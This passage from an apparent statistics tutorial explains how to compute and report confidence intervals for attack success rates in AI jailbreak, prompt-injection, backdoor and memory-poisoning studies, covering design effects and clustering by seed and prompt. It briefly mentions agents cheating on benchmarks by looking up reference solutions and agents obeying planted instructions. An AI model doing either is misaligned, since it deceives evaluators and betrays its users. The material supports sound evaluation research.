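For all five seeds, z²/n is 3.8416 ÷ 500 = 0.00768. This gives

centre = (0.51 + 0.00384) ÷ 1.00768 = 0.5099

half-width = 1.96 × √(0.0004998 + 0.0000038) ÷ 1.00768 = 0.0437

The interval is therefore 46.6% to 55.4%. The same calculation for the three usable seeds gives 79.4% to 87.7%:

| | All seeds | Usable seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and trials | 255 of 500 | 252 of 300 |
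| ASR | 51% | 84% |
| Centre of the interval | 50.99% | 83.57% |
| Half-width | 4.37 points | 4.14 points |
| 95% Wilson interval | 46.6% to 55.4% | 79.4% to 87.7% |

Leaving out the failed seeds removes 200 trials, yet the interval gets slightly narrower because p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and falls as the rate moves towards 0% or 100%. A reader who takes a narrow interval as a sign of careful measurement would trust the usable-seed ASR a little more than the all-seed ASR.

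The two 95% intervals are 24 points apart, even though they come from the same experiment, because each allows only for chance variation around its own estimand and not for the change in denominator. With ten times as many prompts and the same rates, the intervals would narrow to 49.6% to 52.4% and 82.6% to 85.3%, and the gap between them would grow to about 30 points.

The interval can help a reader judge whether a difference between two measured rates might be due to chance. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for several attacks, with 100 trials for each attack and model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attack scored 70% (60.4% to 78.1%) and another 9% (4.8% to 16.2%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best attack scored 85% (76.7% to 90.7%) and the next best 84%, so those results give no reason to prefer either one. According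 to the paper, these intervals do not measure how much the rates would vary across newly drawn evaluation sets.

### The Wald interval

Most textbooks teach a simpler formula, the *Wald interval*:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

It starts from the same reasoning as the Wilson interval but uses the observed rate p̂ to calculate the standard deviation, where Wilson uses each candidate value of p. This avoids the quadratic equation. For the 500 trials in the example, the shortcut makes no difference to one decimal place. With fewer trials, or rates near 0% or 100%, it does:

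| Successes and trials | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 3 of 100 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 255 of 500 | 46.6% to 55.4% | 46.6% to 55.4% | 46.5% to 55.5% |

The last column shows the "exact" interval, discussed below. Seed 5 had 3 successes in 100 trials, and its Wald interval includes negative success rates, which are impossible.

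Statisticians judge an interval method by its *coverage*, the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true rate. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that the coverage of the 95% Wald interval is often below 95%, even in cases that look easy. Adding trials can also lower the coverage. With a true rate of 50%, it is 85.4% for 12 trials, 95.1% for 17, 90.4% for 18 and 91.9% for 40.

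This erratic behaviour persists in large samples. With a true rate of 0.5%, which might be realistic for an attack on a strong defence, the coverage is 94.5% for 591 trials and 79.2% for 592. The drop comes from experiments with exactly one success, which occur about 15% of the time. The upper end of their interval is just above 0.5% with 591 trials but just below it with 592, so at 592 trials all of these intervals miss the true rate.

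Textbooks often add a condition, such as at least five or ten expected successes and as many expected failures. Brown and colleagues show that such rules don't work well. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, a team would expect 20 of each, but the coverage is only 91.9%. They conclude that nobody should use the Wald interval.

More recent work on language models supports this. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 20,000 evaluations at each of several sizes, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time when single questions were resampled. The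 Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time, even for small samples.

A shortfall of 2.5 points is tolerable, and a team that has already published Wald intervals for rates near 50% has little to correct. But attacks and defences often have rates near 0% or 100%, where the Wald interval is least accurate, and the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate with software.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

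The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, often called the "exact" interval, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its lower end is the value of p at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of successes is 2.5%. Its upper end is the value of p at which the probability of getting at most that number is 2.5%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage is never below 95% if the trials are independent and share one success rate. But its coverage is often well above 95%, so the interval is wider than it needs to be. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", and Bowyer and colleagues also prefer the Wilson interval.

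The choice between the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals depends on whether 95% coverage should be a minimum or an average. Because successes come in whole numbers, the coverage of any ordinary method changes with the true rate and can't stay at exactly 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval keeps coverage at or above 95%, while the Wilson interval lets it vary above and below 95%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, faced the same choice when estimating how many of the relevant documents a search had found, and aimed for average coverage close to the stated level.

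Kahouadji compared intervals at every sample size from 1 to 100 and every true rate from 1% to 99%, in steps of one percentage point, treating 95% coverage as a minimum. The Wald interval reached that minimum in 14% of these 9,900 combinations and the Wilson interval in 61%. A simplified Wilson interval, which adds two successes and two failures and then applies the Wald formula, reached it in 75%.

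These percentages make the Wilson interval look worse than it is. A combination with a coverage of 94.9% counts as a failure, the same as one with 60%. The count also favours wide intervals, so an interval that always ran from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score. Kahouadji estimated each coverage from 1,000 simulated experiments, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, so many combinations near 95% could have passed or failed by chance.

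Brown and colleagues report that, in large samples with at least five expected successes, coverage can fall as low as 93.6% for the Wilson interval and 87.0% for the Wald interval.

The Wilson interval's coverage can be too low when the true rate is very low. With 100 trials and a true rate of about 0.18%, its coverage is only 84%. The interval contains the true rate when there are no successes, which is the most likely result. But a single success raises the lower end to 0.18%, just above the true rate, and at least one success happens 16% of the time. Brown and colleagues correct this by reducing the lower end when there are one, two or three successes. For one success in 100 trials, the new lower end would be about 0.05%.

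For samples of up to 40 trials, they recommend either the Wilson interval or the *Jeffreys interval*, a Bayesian method that gives similar results. For larger samples, they recommend the version that adds two successes and two failures, mainly because it is easy to remember and calculate. This simplified version gives the same limits as the Wilson formula, to one decimal place, for both rates in the five-seed example. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, who had proposed it, wrote in a published comment on the article that they preferred the Wilson interval for statistical practice and their own for teaching.

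Bayesian intervals also have a more intuitive meaning. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a simple one that treats all success rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. Given that assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside the resulting interval, which is how people often misread ordinary confidence intervals.

The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a pooled ASR. Clopper–Pearson may be better for certifying that a rate is below a fixed limit when guaranteed coverage is needed. With several hundred trials and a rate that isn't extreme, the choice of interval matters much less than the choice of denominator.

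### No successes, or nothing but successes

If an attack never succeeds in n trials, its observed rate is zero and the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, even when n is 1.

The Wilson interval handles this case much better. If p̂ is zero, the condition in the derivation becomes p² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p and rearranging gives

p ≤ z²/(n + z²)

With no successes in 100 trials, the upper limit is 3.84 ÷ 103.84, or 3.7%. If the true rate were 3.7%, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 2.3%. The Clopper–Pearson limit is slightly lower here, at 3.6%, although that method generally gives wider intervals.

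Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, provide a real example. They checked whether AI agents had passed benchmark tasks by cheating, for example by looking up the reference solution. They found no confirmed cheating by GPT-6 Astra in the tasks they compared on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Cheating found | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
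| MCP Atlas | 0 of 184 | 0% to 2.05% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0 of 96 | 0% to 3.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% to 5.35% |
| SWE Atlas TW | 0 of 41 | 0% to 8.57% |

The upper limits differ only because the numbers of tasks differ, so they are not evidence that the model is more likely to cheat on SWE Atlas TW than on MCP Atlas.

The formula also helps a team plan how many trials to run. An upper limit below 1% requires at least 381 trials with no successes, and a limit below 0.1% requires at least 3,838. If a paper tests a defence on 50 prompts and reports an ASR of 0%, the upper limit is 7.1%, so the result is compatible with an attack that works once in every 15 attempts.

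If every trial succeeds, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of n/(n + z²). Lelle's test with 60 successes in 60 prompts has an ASR of 100% and a Wilson interval from 94.0% to 100%.

### Unequal numbers of trials

When every seed has the same number of trials, the pooled rate equals the average of the seeds' rates. Both are 51% in the example. When the numbers differ, the pooled rate weights each seed by its number of trials, instead of weighting all seeds equally as the average does.

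Suppose the team tests seed 1 on 1,000 prompts, perhaps because it wants a precise figure for its best attack, and 900 succeed. The other seeds still have 100 trials each. The pooled rate is now

(900 + 84 + 78 + 0 + 3) ÷ 1,400 = 1,065 ÷ 1,400 = 76.1%

The average over seeds is still 51%. The pooled Wilson interval runs from 73.8% to 78.2%, about half as wide as before, and it no longer contains 51%. The additional trials provide evidence only about seed 1, so the team learns almost nothing from them about what a new seed would achieve, yet the narrower interval makes the result look more precise.

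The gap between the two rates has a simple formula:

pooled rate − average over seeds = covariance of trials and success rate ÷ average number of trials

The covariance is positive if seeds with more trials tend to have higher success rates, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. If the number of trials is unrelated to a seed's success rate, the two rates will be close.

Pooling would be better if all seeds had the same success rate, because every trial would then be equally informative. In the case with 1,400 trials, averaging over seeds would waste much of the data from seed 1 and be only as precise as a pooled rate from about 610 trials. If seeds differ, as they do in the example, the average over seeds is the better estimate of a new seed's success rate.

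Dinu and Zeba face the same choice with test cases instead of seeds. Their main ASR pools all attempts, and they define a second rate that gives each case equal weight. The Wilson interval applies to the pooled rate because the formula needs counts of successes and trials. An average over seeds needs a different kind of interval. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a study of language models that work in teams to guard a perimeter, calculates one result for each of 30 seeds and bases its interval on how much those results vary.

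### One common success rate

The Wilson formula gives the same interval, 46.6% to 55.4%, for any five seeds that total 255 successes in 500 trials. If each seed had succeeded 51 times out of 100, that interval would be a reasonable range for what a new seed might achieve.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and share one success rate. In the example, the seeds clearly don't share one. Separate Wilson intervals for seeds 1, 2 and 3 start at 82.6%, 75.6% and 68.9%, while those for seeds 4 and 5 end at 3.7% and 8.5%. None of the five overlaps the pooled interval.

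## When is the pooled interval too narrow?

Suppose the attack in the five-seed example works with 60% of all possible seeds, and another team repeats the experiment with five new ones. The team has only a 35% chance of getting exactly three working seeds. With two or four, its ASR would be around 34.5% or 67.5%, and the pooled Wilson interval, which extends only about 4 points either way, would miss the true rate of 51%. The 95% interval would therefore contain the true rate in only about a third of such experiments.

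The Wilson formula treats the 500 trials as independent, but the 100 trials in each run share a seed, and every run uses the same 100 prompts.

### Trials that share a seed

When seed 4 diverged, all 100 of its trials failed, so the team learned almost nothing new after the first few failures. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this dependence as the correlation between the outcomes of two trials that share a seed. It is 0 if one trial's outcome doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all trials in a run have the same outcome.

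Suppose each seed has m trials, and each trial has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The variance of a seed's total is the sum of m variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the seed's success rate:

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] ÷ m² = (σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent trials would give σ² ÷ m. The extra factor is the *design effect*:

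design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Averaging over k seeds divides the variance by k with or without the correlation, so the same factor applies to the pooled rate's variance. The *effective sample size* is the number of trials divided by the design effect, which is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

To estimate the design effect, the team compares how much its seeds' rates vary with how much they would vary by chance. The five rates are 90%, 84%, 78%, 0% and 3%, with a mean of 51%:

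observed variance = (0.39² + 0.33² + 0.27² + 0.51² + 0.48²) ÷ 4 = 0.206

variance of independent trials = 0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 100 = 0.0025

The observed variance is about 82 times the variance from the pooled calculation, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.82. The effective sample size is 500 ÷ 82, or about six. The standard error of the ASR is 20 points, compared with 2.2 points from the pooled calculation.

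More prompts would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed k ÷ ρ. With 10,000 prompts per seed, the team's 50,000 trials would still be equivalent to only about six independent trials. Spreading the original 500 trials over 50 seeds, with ten prompts each, would make them equivalent to about 60. That is a much better experiment, but if each seed requires a training run, it needs ten times as many runs.

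The design effect of 82 is a rough estimate because it comes from only five seeds, and the true value could easily be 41 or less. But even a design effect of 10 would leave only 50 effective trials and make the pooled interval about a third as wide as it should be.

The dependence matters only if the team wants to know how attacks trained with new seeds would perform. Suppose it keeps the five trained attacks and tests them on 100 new prompts. The 95% margin of error for their average success rate would be roughly 2.6 to 4.0 points, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same prompts. The pooled interval has a margin of 4.4 points, so it is slightly too wide for this narrower question.

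### Trials that share a prompt

Some prompts are easier than others, and the attack may succeed on an easy prompt under every seed. Suppose the attack succeeded on the same 51 prompts under all five seeds and always failed on the other 49. The total would again be 255 successes in 500 trials, with a pooled interval of 46.6% to 55.4%. But four of the five runs would only have repeated the first one's results, so the team would really have 51 successes in 100 trials, for which the Wilson interval is 41.3% to 60.6%.

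Comparing the seeds would not reveal this problem, because each would score exactly 51%.

When every prompt appears under every seed, the two kinds of likeness add up:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρₛ + (k − 1)ρₚ

Here ρₛ is the intraclass correlation of trials that share a seed, and ρₚ is that of trials that share a prompt. If the outcome depends only on the prompt, every seed gives the same results, so ρₛ is 0 and ρₚ is 1. The design effect is then 5, and 500 trials give as much information as 100 independent ones. In the original example ρₛ is 0.82, so ρₚ is at most 0.18 and the prompts add less than 1 to a design effect of 82.

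In this design, ignoring variation between prompts can never make the pooled interval too narrow by as much as ignoring variation between seeds can, because each prompt has only five trials while each seed has 100. A team that makes a claim only about these 100 prompts can ignore the prompt term, as with NIST's fixed benchmark questions.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this kind of similarity for jailbreaks. They attacked an undefended model three times with the same 100 harmful prompts, running a new search each time, and calculated the correlation between the results of each pair of runs. The correlation is 1 if exactly the same prompts succeed in both runs. The three correlations were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with an average of 0.62.

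They also compared two separate sets of verdicts on the same answers, and these had an average correlation of 0.93. Most of the variation between runs therefore came from the search and not from the judge. (A little came from the model itself. Rerunning identical prompts changed 6.3% of its answers, at settings that should have produced the same text.)

These correlations also imply that repeating the search adds some information about the attack, but regrading the same answers adds very little. With a ρₚ of 0.62 and three runs, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.62 = 2.24, so the 300 trials carry about as much information as 134 independent ones. Grading one run's answers three times would also give 300 verdicts, but at a correlation of 0.93 they would carry only about as much information as 105 independent ones.

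Alotaibi and Ahmed nevertheless count 300 attempts in their Wilson intervals. Their ASR for the undefended model is 74%, with an interval of 69% to 79%. To estimate the ASR for harmful prompts in general, the interval should be about one and a half times as wide.

The paper's main comparison still holds after the correction. A guard model let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another. With three runs, clustering by prompt can produce a design effect of at most 3. Each rate would then be as precise as one from 100 independent trials, and the two intervals would still not overlap.

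The same study reports an intraclass correlation of 0.693, but using it in the formula would give the wrong design effect because it comes from a model of the log-odds of success, not of success itself.

Seeds are probably a smaller problem in this study than in the five-seed example, because Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every prompt its own search with its own seed, so prompts in the same run shared no random numbers. The ASRs look consistent with this. Against the guard model, one kind of attack had ASRs of 22%, 17% and 19% in its three runs. Their standard deviation is 2.5 points, while independent trials would typically give about 4. Seeds are probably a bigger problem in a backdoor study, because all 100 prompts test the same trained model.

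The more often each prompt is repeated, the more the pooled interval understates the uncertainty. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of recommendations rather than attacks, asked four AI models to recommend professionals such as estate agents and recorded whether each answer named a person. Each model received 120 prompts five times, which gave 2,400 answers, or 20 per prompt. The intraclass correlation was only 0.258, but the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

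Correcting for the shared prompts changed one of Żatuchin's conclusions. On nine questions asked both in English and in a local language, the models named a person in 36.7% of answers to the English version and 15.6% of answers to the local-language version. If all 360 answers were independent, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.000005, which would be very strong evidence that the two rates differ. With the correction, the p-value is 0.074, and Żatuchin concludes that the design cannot settle the question.

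Running each prompt more times would not have solved this, because with 120 prompts and a ρ of 0.258, the effective sample size can never exceed 465. Using 240 prompts with ten answers each would have needed the same 2,400 answers and given an effective sample size of about 720.

### How a few seeds can hide the problem

A team with only three seeds may see no sign of dependence. If seeds fail 40% of the time, all three will work 22% of the time. If a team ran only seeds 1, 2 and 3 from the example, their rates of 90%, 84% and 78% would give a design effect of 2.7, and the team would treat its 300 trials as equivalent to about 112 independent ones. It might attribute the spread to chance, since three equally good seeds would differ at least this much about 7% of the time. Nothing in its data would suggest a design effect of 82. A team that runs all five seeds and leaves out the two failures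 gets the same misleading estimate.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They study AI agents that write conclusions to a memory and reread them later. They plant some false records and count a run as captured if the memory ends up mostly false. Each seed selects a topic, and they run five models on it.

Differences between seeds appeared to explain 2.0% of the variance in the results with three seeds, but explained 68.8% with nine. The design effect was therefore about 1 + 4 × 0.688 = 3.75, so Chen and colleagues had based all their summary intervals on the wrong unit, and the five runs under one seed gave only as much information as 1.33 independent runs.

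A follow-up with 44 seeds, or 220 runs in each condition, gave a design effect of about 3.6. Using just three seeds from the same data lowered the estimate to between 1.33 and 1.68. The dependence was therefore already present, but three seeds were too few to show it.

The rates estimated from three seeds were just as unreliable. One model was never captured with three seeds but was captured 68% of the time with 44. Three seeds also suggested that a model's early tendency to copy false records almost perfectly predicted how often it would be captured, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92. With 44 seeds, the correlation fell to between 0.31 and 0.80, depending on how early the copying was measured, and the claim was withdrawn. Another predicted ranking of the models looked slightly wrong with three seeds but was exactly right with 44.

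A small number of seeds gives only a noisy estimate of the design effect. If five seeds have the same true success rate, their estimated design effect will exceed about 2.4 by chance in one experiment out of 20. With three seeds, that threshold is 3.0. A real design effect of 2 or 3 is therefore easy to mistake for noise, even though it makes the proper interval 40% to 70% wider than the pooled one.

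The number of trials in each group matters as much as their likeness:

| Case | Trials | Sharing | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-seed example | 500 | 100 per seed | 0.82 | 82 | 6 |
| Chen and colleagues, 44 seeds | 220 | 5 per seed | 0.65 | 3.6 | 61 |
| Żatuchin | 2,400 | 20 per prompt | 0.26 | 5.9 | 407 |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, main attack | 300 | 3 per prompt | 0.62 | 2.2 | 134 |
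| Alotaibi and Ahmed, other attack | 300 | 3 per prompt | 0.30 | 1.6 | 188 |

The answers in Żatuchin's study are much less alike than the results of the main jailbreak attack, but their design effect is larger because each prompt has 20 answers. Pooling can still make the interval too narrow when the intraclass correlation (ρ) is low if the groups are large. For example, with a ρ of 0.05 and 100 trials per seed, the design effect is about 6.

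Pooling can understate uncertainty much less when two treatments are compared on the same seeds. In such a comparison by Chen and colleagues, the design effect was only 1.14 to 1.47, because a difficult topic affected both treatments and its effect largely cancelled out of the difference. A team comparing two attacks could get the same benefit by running both from the same base models, unless a seed that makes one attack fail leaves the other unaffected.

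### Pooling in published studies

Pooling over seeds is sound when the seed only determines which test items are drawn. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) tests whether AI agents pick suitable tools when other people have added misleading ones to the list. It pools 1,000 trials over five seeds. Each trial draws a new request and new misleading tools, and the agent is the same in every trial, so trials that share a seed are no more alike than trials with different seeds.

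The results support this. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.8 points on average and never more than 3.1. If each seed had 200 trials, chance alone would give about 2.8 points at a success rate of 20%. (The paper uses a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which relies on independence just as the Wilson interval does.)

Pooling is also reasonable in *MaSRead* (Baquero, Brito and Resende, 2026), which tests how well a language model answers questions from a shared memory. Three seeds generate the questions by filling templates with random words and numbers, and the model stays the same. For the hardest type of question, the paper reports 44% accuracy on 300 questions, with a Wilson interval of 39% to 50%. That interval is valid for new questions from the same templates, but not for other kinds of question.

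A jailbreak study could meet the same condition by giving every seed its own prompts and running a separate search for each prompt. Most studies instead reuse their prompts across seeds. Monteuuis and colleagues counted every combination of prompt and seed as a separate trial in a Wilson interval, although their repeated searches differed between seeds by up to 20 points in most cases and by 50 in one.

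The number of prompt-seed combinations is also unclear. The paper's appendix gives 1,000 prompts and five seeds, which makes 5,000 trials. But the main text mentions a ten-prompt test set, which would make only 50, and the prompts come from JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful prompts. At an ASR of 50%, the margin of error would be 1.4 points with 5,000 trials and 13.4 points with 50.

The smaller margin would be wrong in either case. Ten prompts would not provide 5,000 independent trials. If there were 1,000 prompts per seed, chance would rarely separate the highest and lowest of five seeds by more than 6 or 7 points, so gaps of 20 points would mean that the seeds differ and the trials are not independent. Readers should check the count against the underlying data before using these intervals.

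*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on deepfake detectors, running each attack on the same images with three seeds. It counts an image as a success if the attack worked with at least two seeds, so the Wilson interval is based on 713 images instead of 2,139 trials. For the main result, 316 successes (44.3%), the interval is 40.7% to 48.0%. Pooling the trials would have counted each image three times and given a margin of about 2.1 points instead of 3.7.

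But the majority vote changes the estimand. If an attack has a 40% chance of succeeding on each image, independently for each seed, it will succeed on most of the three seeds for only 35% of images. If the chance is 10%, that falls to less than 3% of images. Averaging the three outcomes for each image would keep the original ASR, but the Wilson formula would no longer apply because it requires a yes-or-no outcome for each image.

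Majority votes also work poorly when whole runs fail. In the five-seed example, a prompt would need three successes out of five to count as a success, and seeds 4 and 5 contribute almost none. The majority-vote ASR would be between 52% and 81%, depending on which prompts each seed succeeded on. If seed 3 had diverged too, the majority-vote ASR would fall to 3% at most, while the all-seed ASR would fall only from 51% to 35.4%.

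None of this mattered much in Korgialas and colleagues' study, because their results hardly differed between seeds. They report the standard deviation between seeds separately, and for their own attack it was at most 1.2 points. That separate figure is essential because an interval based on 713 images doesn't account for how results would vary with new seeds.

When a seed controls training, testing more outputs does little to show how reliable the training is. In *GenoTrace*, Yang and Liu (2026) trained small genome models on DNA sequences from a larger model to see whether a hidden watermark would carry over. They trained three models for each setting and tested 200 outputs from each model. They warn that pooling the results does not turn the 600 outputs into "independent training replicates".

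In one test, the detection rates for the three models ranged from 44% to 50%, with an average of 47%. Their standard deviation was 3 points, and chance alone would give about 3.5, so pooling would have seemed safe. The pooled interval could still be too narrow, because three training runs can easily miss an occasional complete failure, however many outputs the team tests.

The wording of an attack can act like a seed. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) study prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They tried eight versions of an attack on GPT-4o, with 20 trials each, and got 64 successes in 160 trials, an ASR of 40% with a Wilson interval of 32.7% to 47.7%. But three versions never worked, two always worked, and the other three succeeded 10%, 40% and 70% of the time.

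The pooled interval is far too narrow for new versions. The design effect is about 16, so the 160 trials give only about as much information as ten independent trials. The interval is too wide for a repeat with the same eight versions. The outcomes of five of them were almost certain, so the margin of error should be about 4 points instead of 7.5.

Rahman and Kim ran the same configuration a second time and got 51 successes, or 31.9%, which is 8 points away from the first run. With the same eight wordings, chance in the individual trials would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so something else probably varied between the runs. The gap looks unremarkable if we only compare the two runs' Wilson intervals, because they overlap.

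They point out that a Wilson interval covers only the sampling of trials and leaves out variation between runs and between wordings. When they rewrote one successful version in five ways, ASR ranged from 0% to 100% across the wordings. They therefore call their pooled rates descriptive and avoid ranking conditions when the gap between them is no larger than two identical runs might show. Estimating a design effect would not fully solve the problem, because they wrote the wordings themselves rather than drawing a random sample of what attackers might write.

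## Which interval should be reported when seeds disagree?

The 500 trials in the five-seed example give about as much information as six independent ones, so any sound interval for the average ASR over new seeds will be very wide. The average is also a poor summary here, because three seeds score between 78% and 90%, two score close to zero, and none is near the average of 51%. Reporting how many seeds worked and the ASR among those seeds, with an interval for each, is more informative.

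### Intervals for the average over seeds

The simplest method calculates one success rate per seed and then treats those rates as the data. For k seeds whose rates have a standard deviation s, the *t-interval* is

mean ± t × s ÷ √k

The multiplier t is 4.30 for three seeds and 2.78 for five, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of seeds grows. It is larger for small samples because a few seeds give an unreliable estimate of s. In the example, s is 45.4 points:

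51 ± 2.78 × 45.4 ÷ √5 = 51 ± 56 points

The interval runs from −5% to 107%, so it includes every possible ASR. The method also assumes that seed rates roughly follow a bell curve, which these do not. It is more useful when seeds agree. For the two backdoor settings in which Lelle's three seeds had standard deviations of 2.4 and 17.1 points, the margins would be ±6 and ±42 points.

A Wilson interval based on the effective sample size estimates the same average but always stays between 0% and 100%. For a rate of 51% and an effective sample size of 6.06, the interval is 19% to 82%.

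The weak point of this method is the design effect, which the team has to estimate from five seeds. Nath, Saha and Wang (2022), in *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk*, give a standard formula for the intraclass correlation that compares the variation between clusters with the variation within them. For the example it gives 0.71 instead of 0.82, and an interval of 21% to 80%. They also describe a correction for small numbers of clusters, which multiplies the effective sample size by the square of a ratio of two t multipliers:

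6.06 × (1.965 ÷ 2.776)² = 3.04

The multiplier is 1.965 for 500 trials and 2.776 for five seeds. The corrected interval is 13% to 88%. With only five seeds, it is preferable to the uncorrected interval.

A *cluster bootstrap* needs no formula for the variance:

1. Draw five seeds at random from the five, with replacement, so that some may appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all 100 trials of each drawn seed together, and calculate the ASR.
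3. Repeat this thousands of times, then drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results.

Five seeds allow only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, which is few enough to enumerate. The resulting interval is 17% to 85%.

The method is very general. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, it is the only procedure that works with every model for clustered data. Some attack researchers already use it. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the memory of AI agents, resamples whole test cases 10,000 times because the queries within a case are not independent. (If several cases came from the same template, the template would be the right unit to resample.)

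| Method | 95% interval | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Wilson | 47% to 55% | ASR if all 500 trials were independent |
| t-interval | 0% to 100% (cut off at the limits) | Average ASR over new seeds |
| Wilson, effective sample size | 19% to 82% | Average ASR over new seeds |
| Same, corrected for few seeds | 13% to 88% | Average ASR over new seeds |
| Cluster bootstrap | 17% to 85% | Average ASR over new seeds |
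| Wilson, working seeds | 23% to 88% | Share of new seeds that work |

### The bootstrap with few seeds

The bootstrap interval in the table is narrower than the t-interval mainly because it doesn't adjust for the small number of seeds. The method's mathematical justification usually requires many clusters (here, seeds). Chen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring test under nonparametric random effects model*, prove that a cluster bootstrap is valid for testing timber strength, where pieces from the same lot tend to be alike, but their proof holds only as the number of lots grows without limit.

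With three seeds, a bootstrap resample has a 1 in 27 chance, or 3.7%, of drawing the lowest-scoring seed all three times. That is more than the 2.5% that the method drops at each end, so the "95%" interval always runs from the lowest observed rate to the highest. All three seeds will be on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so this interval contains the median only 75% of the time. With five seeds whose rates follow a bell curve, a bootstrap interval contains the true mean about 85% of the time.

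*Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarks in reinforcement learning, measured how often bootstrap intervals miss the true value at different numbers of seeds. It concludes that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much compute.

Two-peaked results cause another problem, which affects the t-interval too. If 60% of all seeds work, then in about 9% of experiments all five seeds will work or all five will fail. The five rates will then be close together, so any interval based on their spread will be narrow and far from 51%. The t-interval would contain 51% in nearly all other experiments, so its coverage would be about 91%.

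If every seed scored exactly 51%, the bootstrap interval would run from 51% to 51%. Dinu and Zeba warn that such an interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty. The team should then use a wider interval, such as one that treats prompts as the clusters.

### Counting seeds instead of trials

If each seed clearly works or clearly fails, the team can treat each seed as one yes-or-no trial. Three of the five seeds worked, and the Wilson formula for 3 successes in 5 trials gives an interval of 23% to 88%. This interval estimates the share of seeds that produce a working attack, not the ASR.

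An interval based on the count of working seeds stays wide even when the seeds agree by luck. If all five seeds work, the Wilson interval for the true share of seeds that work is 57% to 100%, which still includes 60%. If the true share is 60%, the interval misses it only when all five seeds fail, which happens about 1% of the time.

The number of test questions has no effect on this interval. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training language models with random rewards, tests each model on 200 questions but treats the training seeds as its sample. If none of eight runs succeeds, its exact interval for the success rate is still wide, extending up to 36.9%, even though the runs produce 1,600 scored answers.

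Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The study tests whether a detector can recognise attacks on an AI agent's memory from a telltale sequence of steps in the agent's log. In one experiment, none of 141 successful attacks left that sequence. But the 141 attacks came from only nine distinct scenarios. With no events, the Wilson upper limits are

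by trial: 3.84 ÷ (141 + 3.84) = 2.65%

by scenario: 3.84 ÷ (9 + 3.84) = 29.9%

Leong treats the higher limit as the main result because the lower one "assumes independence the design does not support". Both are limits on how often a successful attack would leave the telltale sequence, not on the attack success rate, since all 141 attacks had succeeded.

The 29.9% limit is cautious because counting scenarios amounts to assuming an intraclass correlation of 1, meaning that all attacks within a scenario have the same outcome. This assumption cannot be tested with these data because there were no events, and so no variation from which to estimate the correlation. If the correlation were 0.5 and the scenarios were of equal size, the limit would be about 18%.

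In two other tests, the choice of unit decided whether the study met its own target. Leong had registered in advance that an upper limit of 10% or less would count as confirmation:

| Events | Scenarios | Upper limit by trial | Upper limit by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 28 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 0 of 62 | 33 | 5.8% | 10.4% |

Both tests failed when counted by scenario, though they would have passed if counted by trial. Pooling them gives 0 of 112 trials over 35 distinct scenarios, many of which appear in both tests, with an upper limit of 9.9%. Leong does not count this as a pass because the original plan did not include pooling.

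Even the cluster count can be wrong. Leong later found that one list of 36 scenarios contained only 12 distinct ones, because one of the factors that was supposed to vary had no effect. Seeds could be overcounted in the same way if a bug made two runs use the same seed.

### The two-part report

A count of working seeds doesn't tell readers how well the working attacks perform, so the team should report that separately. For the example, the two parts would be:

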